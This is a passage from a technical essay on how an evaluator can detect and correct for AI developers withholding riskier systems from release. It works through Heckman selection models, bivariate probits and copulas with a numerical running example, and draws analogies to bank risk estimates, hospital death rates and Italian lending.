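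The test becomes possible when developers release systems to different degrees, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In the running example, suppose that the developer gives general release to the 500 systems it likes best and limited release to the next 300. Suppose also that each system gets the same exposure and that the type of release does not itself affect risk:

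| Type of release | Systems | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Limited | 300 | 30 | 10% |

All the systems look identical to the evaluator, so they form one cell. If the developer's choice were unrelated to risk, the expected split of the 40 incidents would be 25 under general release and 15 under limited release. The chi-squared statistic for the actual split is 25.3, and a value that large would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The developer must have used information that the evaluator lacks.

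The correlation between general release and incidents in this table is only -0.18, although ρ is -0.6. It is weaker because yes-or-no data don't record how strongly the developer favoured each system or how close each one came to an incident, and because the 200 riskiest-looking systems are missing. The test can therefore detect private information, but the evaluator should not use -0.18 as an estimate of ρ.

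The test requires equal exposure under limited and general release. If each limited release had a fifth of the exposure of a general release, and incidents fell in proportion, the 300 systems would cause 6 incidents instead of 30. Their rate would be 2%, the same as under general release, and the test would find no difference. Poor reporting of incidents among a small group of customers could hide the difference in the same way.

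The evaluator must also choose how to measure the degree of release, such as by the number of users or by the abilities the developer leaves switched on, and this choice can change the result. In Danish car insurance, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen found a significant correlation between cover and claims when they measured cover relative to the premium, but not when they measured it in money.

### How many systems the test needs

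The running example has far more systems than an evaluator is likely to have. The table below shows roughly how many systems of each release type an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming equal group sizes and independent outcomes.

| Rate under general release | Rate under limited release | Systems needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
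| 2% | 10% | 140 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,460 |

Detecting even the large difference in the running example requires about 280 systems in total. The agent index compiled by Staufer and colleagues covers 30. If an evaluator split 30 systems evenly between the two types of release, it could expect about two incidents, which is too few to support any conclusion.

If the evaluator counts each update as a separate system, it needs more systems, because updates to the same model share flaws. Suppose each model has 20 updates, all with the same type of release, and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2. The evaluator would then need 4.8 times as many systems, or about 670 in each group instead of 140. Pooling data from several developers helps only if the evaluator accounts for differences in how they build, release and monitor their systems.

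Studying more frequent outcomes is a better way to gain statistical power. An evaluator could compare rates of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, which provide many observations for each system. The results would apply to that misbehaviour, but the developer might have quite different information about rare disasters.

### Comparing reported risk with realised risk

If a developer publishes numerical estimates of risk, an evaluator can compare them with what happens. Bank regulators have used banks' own estimates of risk since the Basel II rules of 2007, which let banks with approved models estimate the probability that each borrower would default. A lower estimate reduced the capital (funding from shareholders) that the bank had to hold against the loan, so banks had a reason to report low risk.

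In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether German banks acted on private information. Their data covered loans of at least €1.5 million from 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted the new model-based approach. These banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so two of them could be lending to the same firm in the same year under different rules. Both had to estimate the firm's chance of default within a year, but the estimate affected the capital requirement only for the bank whose loan was under the new rules.

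For the same firm in the same year, default estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected the capital requirement. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues reported that the estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Using actual default rates instead would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

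An honest mistake could also produce estimates that are too low, so Behn and colleagues looked for signs of what the banks believed. Banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, even though their reported estimates did not reflect higher risk. The underestimates were also larger where banks had more to gain, such as at banks short of capital. They were worse among loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered them. Behn and colleagues say that Plosser and Santos (2014), who compared different banks' ratings of the same loans, confirmed these findings in another setting.

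An evaluator of AI could use the same design if two companies estimated the risk of the same model and only one of them would face tighter rules if its estimate were high. A developer and a cloud provider that resells its model might be such a pair. The evaluator could again infer beliefs from prices, for instance if a developer reported a low risk to its regulator but bought unusually expensive liability insurance.

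A simpler check needs only one developer's estimates. If the developer in the running example had reported a 1% risk for each of its 500 general releases, the evaluator would expect 5 incidents and see 10. If the true risk were 1%, there would be 10 or more incidents about 3% of the time. The evaluator would need about 980 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true risk was 2%. A reported rate of misbehaviour is much easier to check. If a developer reported 10 bad replies per 100,000 and the true rate was 20 per 100,000, the evaluator would have the same chance of detecting the difference with about 100,000 independent replies from a single model.

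## Correcting a continuous risk measure with the Heckman model

An evaluator who has detected private information still has to work out how much it distorts the public record. The Heckman model estimates this with two linked equations, one for the developer's release decision and one for the outcome. James Heckman and other economists developed it in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers can see only for people who have jobs.

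The model needs a continuous outcome, such as a severity score. Yes-or-no incidents require a different version. In the running example, suppose the evaluator can now measure the hidden variable H for every released system and uses it as a severity score, with higher scores for worse systems. The score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all 1,000 candidates, but the evaluator does not know this mean and wants to estimate it.

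A continuous risk score might be an expert rating of harm or the logarithm of a misbehaviour rate. Taking logarithms helps when a few systems score far above the rest, because the Heckman model works best when the outcome has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. But an insurer can learn little about rare, very large losses from an average of logarithms, so it would need more than a corrected mean.

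### The two equations

The developer releases a system if

zα + u > 0

and the system's severity, which the evaluator sees only after release, is

Y = xβ + ε

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| z | Variables in the evaluator's data that affect release | A constant |
| α | The weights on those variables | zα = 0 under the present rule |
| u | Unobservables behind release, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | R |
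| Y | Severity score | H |
| x | Variables in the evaluator's data that affect severity | A constant |
| β | The weights on those variables | xβ = 0 |
| ε | Unobservables behind severity, with mean 0 | H |
| σ | Standard deviation of ε | 1 |
| ρ | Correlation between u and ε | -0.6 |

Under the looser rule, the developer releases every system with R above -0.84, which corresponds to raising zα from 0 to 0.84. Fixing the standard deviation of u at 1 does not restrict the model, because the evaluator sees only whether zα + u is positive, and doubling both zα and u would not change any decision.

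The model also assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average of ε at a given u is a linear function of u.

### Mean severity among released systems

The correction follows from these assumptions in three steps:

1. Joint normality means that ε = ρσu + v, where v has mean 0 and is independent of u. Release depends on u but not on v, so v also averages 0 among released systems. Their mean ε is therefore ρσ times their mean u.
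2. The developer releases a system when u is above -zα. The evaluator therefore needs the mean of a standard normal variable above a cut-off.
3. Above a cut-off of -c, this mean is φ(c)/Φ(c). Here φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c, and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of c, which equals the share of systems released. The numerator comes from adding up u × φ(u) over all values above -c. The total is φ(c), because the slope of the normal curve at u is -u × φ(u).

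Statisticians call φ(c)/Φ(c) the *inverse Mills ratio* and often write it as λ(c). The mean severity of released systems is then

xβ + ρσλ(zα)

which is the population mean plus ρσ times the inverse Mills ratio. For withheld systems, the mean is xβ - ρσφ(zα)/(1 - Φ(zα)). With ρσ = -0.6 and a true mean of 0, the formulas give these values:

| Share released | Inverse Mills ratio | Mean severity, released | Mean severity, withheld |
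|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | -0.84 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.80 | -0.48 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.35 | -0.21 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.03 | -0.02 | 1.60 |

As the developer releases more of its candidates, the public record reflects all of them more accurately, but the few it still withholds are worse on average. The same formulas give the average severity of marginal systems. The 300 systems that the looser rule adds average 0.24, because they raise the mean from -0.48 for 500 systems to -0.21 for 800.

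### Selection bias as an omitted variable

An ordinary regression of severity on x, using only released systems, leaves out the term ρσλ(zα). The central point of Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (a 1977 working paper, published in a journal in 1979) was that outcomes missing because of selection affect a regression in the same way as a missing explanatory variable. An evaluator who can estimate that variable can include it in an ordinary regression.

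The omission shifts the estimated average whenever ρ is not 0. It also distorts comparisons between kinds of system if their release rates differ. Suppose chatbots and agents both have a true mean severity of 0, but the developer releases 80% of its chatbots and only 50% of its agents. Released chatbots will average -0.21 and released agents -0.48, so the agents will look safer because the developer was more selective in releasing them.

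A variable that affects only release can seem to affect severity. In Heckman's example, having children may influence whether a woman takes a job but not the wage an employer would offer her. Among women with jobs, those with children may still earn less or more because of which women chose to work. Similarly, the legal backlog in the earlier example could seem to make released systems safer even if it had no effect on their safety.

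The bias can be larger for one outcome than for another in the same data. Heckman studied 1,735 married American women aged 30 to 44, of whom 812 worked in 1966. He found that selection substantially affected estimates of how many hours women would work, but found little sign that it affected estimates of hourly wages.

### The two-step estimator

Heckman's two-step estimator puts the missing ratio back into the regression:

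1. Fit a probit model of release on z, using all candidates, both released and withheld. This gives an estimate of α.
2. Use that estimate to calculate zα for each released system, and then the ratio φ(zα)/Φ(zα).
3. Regress severity on x and the ratio, using only released systems. The coefficients on x estimate β. The coefficient on the ratio, known as the Mills coefficient, estimates ρσ.
4. Correct the standard errors. The usual ones are wrong because the ratio is itself an estimate, and because the spread of severity among released systems depends on the release rate. The evaluator can use Heckman's formula or a bootstrap, which repeats all the earlier steps on many random resamples of the candidates.

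The evaluator can then separate ρ from σ by calculating how much selection has reduced the variance of severity. Among the 500 released systems in the example, the variance is 0.77 instead of 1. According to the model, selection reduces the variance by (ρσ)² × λ(λ + zα), which is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23. Adding this back to 0.77 gives a variance of 1, so σ = 1, and dividing the Mills coefficient by σ gives ρ = -0.6.

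These steps are easy to get wrong. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of the method, and found important problems in the vast majority. Some researchers had used a logit model instead of a probit, miscalculated the ratio or left the standard errors uncorrected. An easy mistake in calculating the ratio is to divide by the share withheld instead of the share released. At a release rate of 80%, this gives 1.40 instead of 0.35, but at 50% both versions give 0.80, so a check on evenly split data would not reveal the mistake.

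The name lambda also causes confusion, because the manual entry for Stata's widely used *heckman* command uses it for the coefficient ρσ, while many papers use it for the inverse Mills ratio.

### Recovering the true mean from two release rates

Suppose that the legal backlog cuts the release rate from 80% to 50%, and that the developer has 1,000 similar candidates in months with a backlog and another 1,000 in months without one:

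| Months | Released | Inverse Mills ratio | Mean severity, released |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backlog | 500 of 1,000 | 0.80 | -0.48 |
| Without a backlog | 800 of 1,000 | 0.35 | -0.21 |

The regression in step 3 fits a straight line through these two points, with slope (-0.48 + 0.21) / (0.80 - 0.35) = -0.6, which is ρσ. The ratio would be 0 if the developer released every candidate, so the intercept is the mean for all candidates. The evaluator therefore recovers the true mean, -0.21 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0, without seeing any withheld system.

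This works only because the backlog is an instrument, with no effect of its own on severity. If the two rows were agents and chatbots instead, the evaluator could not tell whether the gap of 0.27 came from selection or from a real difference in risk.

Real data would also contain sampling error. With 1,000 candidates in each row, the 95% confidence interval for ρσ would run from about -0.84 to -0.36, and the interval for the true mean from about -0.14 to 0.14. With only 50 candidates in each row, the interval for ρσ would run from about -1.7 to 0.5. That interval includes zero, so we could not tell whether the developer holds back its riskier or its safer systems.

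*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) tested the correction on simulated data with a known answer. Each simulation had 2,000 cases, half of them with visible outcomes, and a correlation of 0.9 between the unobservables. Howe checked how often 90% prediction intervals contained the true outcome for the kinds of case least likely to be observed. With an instrument, the two-step method's intervals did so 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a standard set of neural networks. Reweighting the networks' data lowered their figure to 43.1%, even though Howe supplied the exact selection probabilities. Reweighting gave extra weight to the few cases selected despite a low probability of selection, and these had the most unusual unobservables.

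### The full likelihood

The alternative to the two-step method is maximum likelihood, which estimates both equations together. It searches for the values of α, β, ρ and σ that make the whole dataset most probable. Each system contributes one term to the total, where e = (Y - xβ)/σ is the standardised gap between its severity and the prediction:

- **Withheld system:** log Φ(-zα)
- **Released system:** log Φ((zα + ρe) / √(1 - ρ²)) - e²/2 - log(σ√(2π))

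A withheld system contributes to the likelihood the probability that the developer would withhold it. A released system contributes the probability density of its severity, multiplied by the chance that the developer would release a system that severe. Under the present rule in the example, a system with a severity of 1 has a 23% chance of release, while one with a severity of -1 has a 77% chance. Unlike the probit in the two-step method, maximum likelihood uses the severity of every released system as evidence about the release rule.

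### When to prefer each estimator

If the model is correct, maximum likelihood is more precise than the two-step method. *The Heckman Sample Selection Model*, an online tutorial, compares the two on 5,000 simulated cases with a true ρ of 0.8. The two-step estimate of ρ was 0.77 and the maximum likelihood estimate was 0.79. The standard error of the Mills coefficient was 0.061 with the two-step method and 0.033 with maximum likelihood, so the two-step method would have needed about 3.5 times as much data to be as precise.

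The two-step method relies on weaker assumptions than maximum likelihood. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) explains that it requires u to be normal and the mean of ε to be linear in u, but ε need not be normal. Maximum likelihood requires u and ε to be jointly normal. It can also fail when the sample is small. In a Stata manual example with 150 simulated cases, 63 of them with visible outcomes, maximum likelihood converged to ρ = 1, and the standard errors on the main coefficients were so small that a careless reader could mistake the result for a very precise one. The cases did come from a Heckman model, and other random draws from the same model did not cause this problem.

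An estimate of ρ at 1 or -1 is therefore a warning, even if the software reports no error. Howe fitted 13 models of which benchmark results AI papers report, all without an instrument, and got such estimates in 8. The two-step method can even produce a ρ above 1 or below -1, which is impossible for a correlation. It usually still returns an answer when maximum likelihood fails, but Stata advises that there is then little support for fitting a Heckman model to the data at all.

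Flexible outcome models create another problem for maximum likelihood. When Howe used a neural network for the outcome equation, the network could absorb the selection effect, and in one case the estimate of ρ fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Holding ρ at 0 for the first 100 rounds of training fixed this, but Howe recommends the two-step method as the default because it did not need the fix.

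Maximum likelihood is the better main estimate when the evaluator has a simple model, a good instrument and several hundred systems. The two-step method is safer when the data are small or irregular. Running both is worthwhile because the two estimates should roughly agree if the model is right, so a large gap suggests that one of the assumptions has failed.

### Normality

The assumption that u is normal determines how the evaluator extrapolates from the release rates in the data to a release rate of 100%. The evaluator could instead assume that u is uniform, meaning that all values within some range are equally likely. The correction would then be proportional to the share of systems withheld. If the evaluator wrongly assumed a uniform distribution for the two points in the example, the estimated mean would be -0.03 instead of 0. With release rates of 20% and 50%, the error would be larger,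 at 0.12, because the evaluator would have to extrapolate much further.

Winship and Mare report a similar pattern for a simpler, single-equation model. When the evaluator wants only a mean, wrongly assuming normality can cause substantial bias even if the true distribution is close to normal. Maximum likelihood can then do worse than the uncorrected average. The bias was minimal when 75% of outcomes were visible, but substantial in almost all cases when fewer than half were. The evaluator's estimate therefore depends especially heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution when a developer withholds most of its candidates.

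The evaluator can partly check this assumption if the data contain three or more release rates. The mean severities should fall on a straight line when plotted against the inverse Mills ratio, and a bend would indicate a problem. This check isn't possible in the example, which has only two release rates, because a line fits any two points.

*Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) makes the model more flexible by replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely. Other methods do not specify a distribution, but they may be unable to estimate the overall level of risk. *Does the Gender Wage Gap Originate at Labor Market Entry?* (Kim, 2026) used one such method to estimate the gap between men's and women's wages. It could not estimate the intercept, because any constant could belong either to wages or to the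 selection effect. An evaluator could therefore use such a method to compare agents with chatbots, but not to estimate the mean severity of all candidates.

### Linearity

The standard model assumes that the variables in z and x have linear effects. If the true effect of capability on severity is curved, the inverse Mills ratio may pick up the curvature, because the ratio is also a curved function of z.

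Kim used flexible curves and interactions between variables to estimate each person's chance of having a job, which avoided the straight-line assumption for employment. Among recent Korean graduates, these corrections left the estimated wage gap within about one percentage point of the uncorrected figure. An evaluator using the standard model can more simply add squared terms and interactions to both equations and check whether the Mills coefficient keeps its sign and approximate size.

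### Constant variance

The model assumes the same σ and ρ for all systems. If the severity of agents varied twice as much as that of chatbots, with the same ρ of -0.6, ρσ would be -1.2 for agents and -0.6 for chatbots. A single coefficient would correct too little for the agents, too much for the chatbots, or both. The probit also gets the release probabilities wrong if the variance of u differs between systems.

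The evaluator can check whether the residuals vary more for some kinds of system than for others, but has to allow for selection, which reduces the variance even when σ is the same. In the example, σ is 1 in both cases, but the variance is 0.77 when the developer releases half of its candidates and 0.85 when it releases 80%.

*A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters* (2020) lets both σ and ρ depend on observed variables. This could suit data from several developers, since some may act on private information more than others. But more flexible methods can perform worse in small samples. The simulations in *Finite sample behavior of two step estimators in selection models* ignored unequal variance in the selection equation, and the ordinary two-step method still performed better under typical conditions than a more flexible method designed to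 be robust.

### A complete list of candidates

The probit needs to include the withheld systems because it estimates the share that the developer releases. If the developer in the example conceals 300 of its 500 withheld systems, the evaluator sees 500 releases out of 700 candidates, a rate of 71%, and calculates a ratio of 0.48 instead of 0.80. Even with the correct ρσ of -0.6, the corrected mean would be -0.19 instead of 0.

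Failures of the other assumptions can leave traces in the data, but a concealed candidate may leave none. To detect one, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as an inspection of the developer's training records. But the evaluator does not always need a full description of every withheld system. Heckman noted that outside information on the probability of selection can replace the list. If all systems look alike to the evaluator, a reliable count of the candidates is enough to calculate the ratio.

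### Interpreting the Mills coefficient

Because σ is positive, the Mills coefficient has the same sign as ρ, so testing whether the coefficient is 0 tests for selection on unobservables. Heckman showed that the usual standard errors are valid for this test, since they need no correction when ρ is 0.

A significant coefficient is evidence of private information only if the rest of the model is right. Curvature, unequal variance or an instrument that directly affects severity can also produce a significant coefficient. Even a real selection effect need not bias the comparison the evaluator cares about. Certo, Busenbark and colleagues (2016), in *Sample selection bias and Heckman models in strategic management research*, point out that selection biases the estimated effect of a variable only if that variable also predicts selection. If the developer released agents and chatbots at the same rate,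 and ρσ was the same for both, selection would shift their mean severities equally and leave the difference unchanged, but the estimated average severity of all candidates would still be wrong.

An insignificant coefficient often means only that the data are weak. With 50 candidates in each row of the backlog example, the test would detect the true ρσ of -0.6 only about one time in five. The estimate is also less precise when the inverse Mills ratio closely follows the other variables in the regression. This is common because, as *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) notes, the ratio is close to a straight line over most of its range. Between release rates of 16% and 84%, it falls from 1.53 to 0.29 and stays within about 0.11 of a straight line between those two points.

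Puhani (1997) reviewed simulation studies in *Foul or Fair?* and concluded that when this overlap is severe, a plain regression on the selected cases is the most robust of the simple methods. In the example, that would mean going back to a mean of -0.48. An evaluator in this position can report that the correction is too imprecise to use, but that imprecision is not evidence that the released record is unbiased.

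The correction can be inaccurate even when researchers apply it carefully to real data. Winship and Mare describe studies that compared Heckman-type estimates of the effects of job-training programmes with the results of randomised experiments. The corrected estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from ordinary regressions, but they often still differed substantially and changed depending on which variables were in the selection equation. The samples were small, so part of the difference may have been due to chance.

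## Joint models for incidents and several linked outcomes

Most incident data are yes-or-no, and the linear Heckman correction does not apply to them. That correction adjusts an average, whereas an incident rate depends on how many systems lie beyond a threshold. Selection changes that number by shifting, narrowing and skewing the distribution. Among the 500 released systems in the running example, the mean of H is -0.48 instead of 0. An evaluator who put only this shift into a probit model would predict an incident rate of 3.9%, about twice the true 2%. If the evaluator also allowed for the smaller variance, the prediction would be 2.2%.

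Some researchers code the outcome as 0 or 1 and fit the linear model anyway. Crawford, Pavanini and Schivardi (2015), in *Asymmetric Information and Imperfect Competition in Lending Markets*, did this as a first check on whether riskier Italian firms were more likely to borrow. This can show the sign of ρ, but the linear model extrapolates badly. In the example, the incident rate is 2% at an inverse Mills ratio of 0.80 and 5% at a ratio of 0.35. A straight line through these points reaches about 7% at a ratio of 0, where the true rate is 10%. The evaluator would then expect 33 incidents from the last 200 systems when the true number is 60.

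### The bivariate probit with selection

The usual solution is a bivariate probit with selection, which *Correcting Sample Selection Bias with Categorical Outcomes* (Boussim, 2025) traces to van de Ven and van Praag (1981). As before, the developer releases a system if zα + u > 0. A released system causes an incident if xβ + ε > 0. The unobservables u and ε are again jointly normal with correlation ρ, but ε now has a standard deviation of 1, for the same reason as u.

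Each candidate falls into one of three groups. In the table, Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively.

| What the evaluator sees | Probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Φ(-zα) | 50% |
| Released, incident | Φ₂(zα, xβ; ρ) | 1% |
| Released, no incident | Φ₂(zα, -xβ; -ρ) | 49% |

Each system adds the logarithm of its group's probability to the log-likelihood, so the example's total is 500 log 0.50 + 10 log 0.01 + 490 log 0.49. Software searches for the α, β and ρ that maximize this total.

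When systems differ in ways the evaluator can see, surprising releases are especially informative about ρ. Crawford and colleagues give the example of a firm that borrows although its visible features make that unlikely, and so probably has strong hidden reasons to borrow. Likewise, if a developer releases a system of a kind it usually withholds, u was probably high. If such systems cause fewer incidents than expected from their visible features, ρ is probably negative.

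### Fitting the example by hand

With one release rate, the evaluator has two free proportions: 50% of candidates are released, and 1% are released and cause an incident. The third proportion, 49%, follows from the other two. But the model has three unknowns, namely zα, xβ and ρ. The release rate fixes zα at 0, which leaves one equation, Φ₂(0, xβ; ρ) = 0.01, for the other two. For any ρ in the table below, some value of xβ solves it:

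| ρ | Incident rate, all candidates | Incidents, 500 released | Incidents, 800 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 2% | 10 | 16 |
| -0.3 | 4% | 10 | 23 |
| -0.6 | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| -0.9 | 30% | 10 | 117 |

All five rows fit the visible record equally well.

The last column shows how a second release rate helps. In months without a legal backlog, the developer releases 800 of 1,000 candidates and the evaluator counts 40 incidents, which matches only ρ = -0.6. There are now four free proportions (50%, 1%, 80% and 4%) and four unknowns, because each kind of month has its own zα, while both kinds share ρ and, by the exclusion restriction, xβ. If the backlog also changed the risk of an incident, xβ would differ between them, and five unknowns would again leave no unique answer.

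The model is *just identified*: it has exactly as many facts as unknowns, so it fits perfectly whether or not its assumptions are right. Sampling error is also large, because the estimates depend on only 50 incidents. With 1,000 candidates in each kind of month, the 95% interval for ρ would run from about -0.8 to -0.2, and the interval for the overall incident rate from about 5% to 15%.

### Changing the form of dependence

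Joint normality is an assumption about systems that nobody outside the developer has seen in use. The evaluator can vary this assumption with a *copula*, a function that joins two distributions into a joint one. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* explains that a copula lets the evaluator change the form of dependence between the variables while keeping each variable's distribution fixed.

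For example, a developer may be poor at ranking ordinary systems but very good at recognising the worst ones. The Clayton copula can represent this. If s is the share of candidates withheld and t the share that would cause an incident, the share in both groups is

(s^(-θ) + t^(-θ) - 1)^(-1/θ)

where a larger θ means stronger dependence. With θ = 1.46 and t = 0.148, the formula gives 0.138 when the developer withholds half of its candidates and 0.108 when it withholds a fifth. Subtracting these from 0.148 leaves visible incidents of 1% and 4%, exactly as in the data. The Frank copula, in which the link is weaker at the extremes, can also fit both release rates:

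| Copula | Incident rate, all candidates | Incidents among the last 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 9% | 50 |
| Normal | 10% | 60 |
| Clayton | 15% | 108 |

An evaluator could not tell which of these three answers is right by collecting more data at the same two release rates. The evaluator should therefore report results under several copulas, especially for questions about the systems that a developer is most reluctant to release.

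Han and Lee (2019), in *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors*, are less worried about the choice of copula. In their simulations, using the wrong copula did little damage as long as the true one belonged to the same broad class, while assuming the wrong distributions for the individual unobservables could badly distort estimated effects. But they studied decisions where outcomes are visible whichever way the decision goes. Withheld AI systems have no observed outcomes, so the evaluator has to extrapolate to them, and the copula matters more.

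### Several kinds of incident

An evaluator can also replace yes-or-no incidents with categories. If the categories are ordered, such as none, minor and severe, an ordered probit uses one severity variable with two thresholds. This separates minor incidents from severe ones, but the evaluator still needs a second release rate. The extra category adds one proportion to the data and one threshold to the model, so the model still has one more unknown than the data can determine.

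Privacy leaks, cyberattacks and harmful medical advice have no natural order, and a developer may know much more about one than another. Boussim's method gives each category its own probability and its own measure of association with selection. With four categories, including no incident, three need separate estimates. An instrument with two values provides two proportions for each of the three, so there are six equations but nine unknowns (three probabilities and six associations). Boussim reaches a unique solution by assuming that the instrument does not change the associations, which leaves three associations and six unknowns in total.

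This assumption could fail even if the backlog has no effect on the systems. If overworked lawyers concentrated on privacy and approved systems despite other problems, release would depend more on privacy risk in backlog months, and the association for privacy leaks would change.

Another option is to connect several outcomes through a *shared latent factor*, a hidden variable that affects all of them. Suppose this factor is general unreliability, and it has a correlation of -0.75 with the developer's inclination to release, 0.8 with serious incidents and 0.9 with bad replies in ordinary use. If unreliability is the only link between these variables, the correlation between release and serious incidents is -0.75 × 0.8 = -0.6, and the correlation between release and bad replies is -0.75 × 0.9 = -0.675. One release decision and four outcomes have ten correlations between them, but a single-factor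 model describes them with only five numbers.

Joint models can use plentiful data on bad replies to make estimates for rare disasters more precise. These estimates will be misleading if developers have private information about disasters that is unrelated to everyday behaviour. For instance, a model can be dangerously good at finding software flaws without being unreliable in conversation.

### When release changes the risk

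So far, we have assumed that a system's risk doesn't depend on how the developer releases it. Han and Lee's model adds a term for the effect of the release decision itself. Like the positive correlation test, it needs outcomes under both of the options being compared. It can therefore compare general release with limited release, but not release with withholding, because withheld systems have no outcomes to observe.

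In the running example, suppose again that the developer gives general release to its 500 preferred systems and limited release to the next 300, with 10 and 30 incidents respectively. If the type of release has no effect on risk, there are four free proportions and four unknowns: xβ, ρ and the two cut-offs between withheld, limited and general release. The evaluator can therefore recover ρ = -0.6 without a backlog. The extra term, an effect of general release on risk, would add a fifth unknown, and the evaluator would again need an instrument.

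Some applied researchers have identified their models by assuming that the unobservables are normally distributed, instead of using an instrument. Han and Lee prove that this fails when the only explanatory variable takes two values. With a continuous variable, they find that identification is weak at best. They construct a near-normal case in which the same data could arise either because the unobservables are uncorrelated and the decision has no effect, or because the unobservables are perfectly correlated and the decision has an effect that hides the correlation.

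### Hospitals that attract sicker patients

*Bayesian Inference for Hospital Quality in a Selection Model* (Geweke, Gowrisankaran and Town, 2003) applies a joint model to a much larger problem than the running example: comparing hospitals by their death rates. A good hospital may attract the sickest patients and so have a misleadingly high death rate, and hospital records contain only crude measures of how ill each patient was.

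The data covered 74,848 pneumonia patients over 65 in 114 Los Angeles County hospitals from 1989 to 1992. About 9.6% died in hospital within ten days. One equation described which hospital a patient entered, and a probit described whether the patient died. The unobserved factors in the two equations could be correlated, with a separate correlation for each hospital.

The instrument was the distance from a patient's home to each hospital. Patients strongly preferred nearby hospitals. Distance and its square explained about 30% of the variance in the choice equation. Geweke and colleagues assumed that distance was unrelated to hidden severity. To protect this assumption, they left out patients who came from nursing homes or other medical facilities, because those facilities may cluster near good hospitals. They also found no significant pattern in estimated hidden severity by postcode.

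The correction widened the gap between hospitals with 151 to 200 beds and those with more than 300. Their raw death rates were 10.0% and 9.6%. According to the joint model, a patient with a 10% chance of dying in one of the largest hospitals would have a 12.1% chance in one with 151 to 200 beds. Sicker patients tended to go to better hospitals, which hid much of the difference in quality in the raw rates. The smallest hospitals also did well, perhaps because they gave antibiotics sooner.

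The weakest part of the model is its treatment of hospital choice. Geweke and colleagues assumed that unobserved preferences for different hospitals were independent, because estimating every correlation between them would have required more than 6,000 extra parameters. A test rejected this assumption in slightly over half of their simulation rounds. They thought the error was probably not severe, but had no practical way to correct it.

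Customers could create the same problem for AI. If companies with dangerous applications choose the developer with the best safeguards, that developer may have the most incidents even though its systems are the safest.

### Loans, borrowing and default

The Italian lending study models three linked outcomes: whether a firm borrows, how much of its credit it uses and whether it defaults. The published version (Crawford, Pavanini and Schivardi, 2018) found a positive correlation between the unobserved factors behind borrowing and default, so firms with more hidden risk were more likely to seek loans.

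*Chapter 10 Applications*, a set of course notes on the published study, reports that the data covered credit lines from 1988 to 1998 and that 6% of new loans defaulted within three years. It also describes a preliminary two-equation model whose instrument, the number of banks in a firm's local market, entered the borrowing equation but not the default equation. The estimated correlation was 0.09 and statistically significant. The estimated correlation between the amount of credit used and default was 0.03.

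These correlations are small. In the running example, correcting for a ρ of -0.09 would raise the estimated incident rate for all candidates from 2% to 2.4%. A statistically significant correlation may therefore have little practical importance.

The full model also includes the interest rate, which can affect default directly by making a loan harder to repay. Banks set rates partly in response to risk, so Crawford and colleagues needed further instruments, including rates in other markets. They then used the model to simulate changes in private information. Doubling the correlations of default with borrowing and with credit use raised the average interest rate by 1.87 percentage points and the default rate from 5.5% to 11.4%.

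The borrowing equation is harder to interpret because the data do not include banks' decisions to approve or refuse loans, and so do not distinguish firms that wanted a loan but did not get one from firms that did not want one. An evaluator of AI has a similar problem if a list of unreleased systems does not distinguish those that worried the developer from those that nobody wanted to buy.

### A system of equations for AI

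The lending model has a close counterpart for AI, with release in place of borrowing, adoption in place of credit use, and incidents in place of default:

- **Release scope:** S = zα + u. The developer withholds the system if S is below 0, gives it a limited release if S is between 0 and c, and gives it a general release if S is above c.
- **Adoption:** A = wη + a, where A is the logarithm of the number of users and w contains variables that affect demand, including release scope.
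- **Incidents:** the system causes an incident if xβ + κA + δG + ε > 0, where G is 1 for a general release and 0 for a limited one.

The coefficient κ measures the effect of having more users, and δ measures any other effect of general release, such as easier access for attackers. The three unobservables have three correlations:

| Unobservables | What a correlation could mean |
|---|---|
| u and ε | Negative if the developer holds back systems with hidden risk |
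| u and a | Positive if the developer releases more widely what it expects to sell |
| a and ε | Positive if a system's hidden appeal comes from risky abilities or attracts risky customers |

A withheld system contributes only Φ(-zα) to the likelihood, because it has no users or incidents. A released system contributes the probability density of its adoption times the probability of its release scope and outcome given that adoption.

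The joint model needs at least two sources of outside variation. The legal backlog could shift release scope, and an outage at a competitor could shift adoption, if the customers who switch are no more dangerous than the others. Without an event like the outage, the evaluator could not tell whether popular systems cause more incidents because they have more users or because the same hidden trait makes them both popular and risky.

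With only 50 incidents, an evaluator should start with the two-equation model and add an equation for adoption only if exposure differs greatly between AI systems. A full system of equations would require many more estimates from the same 50 incidents, and most would be too imprecise to use.

### Priors for small samples and rare incidents

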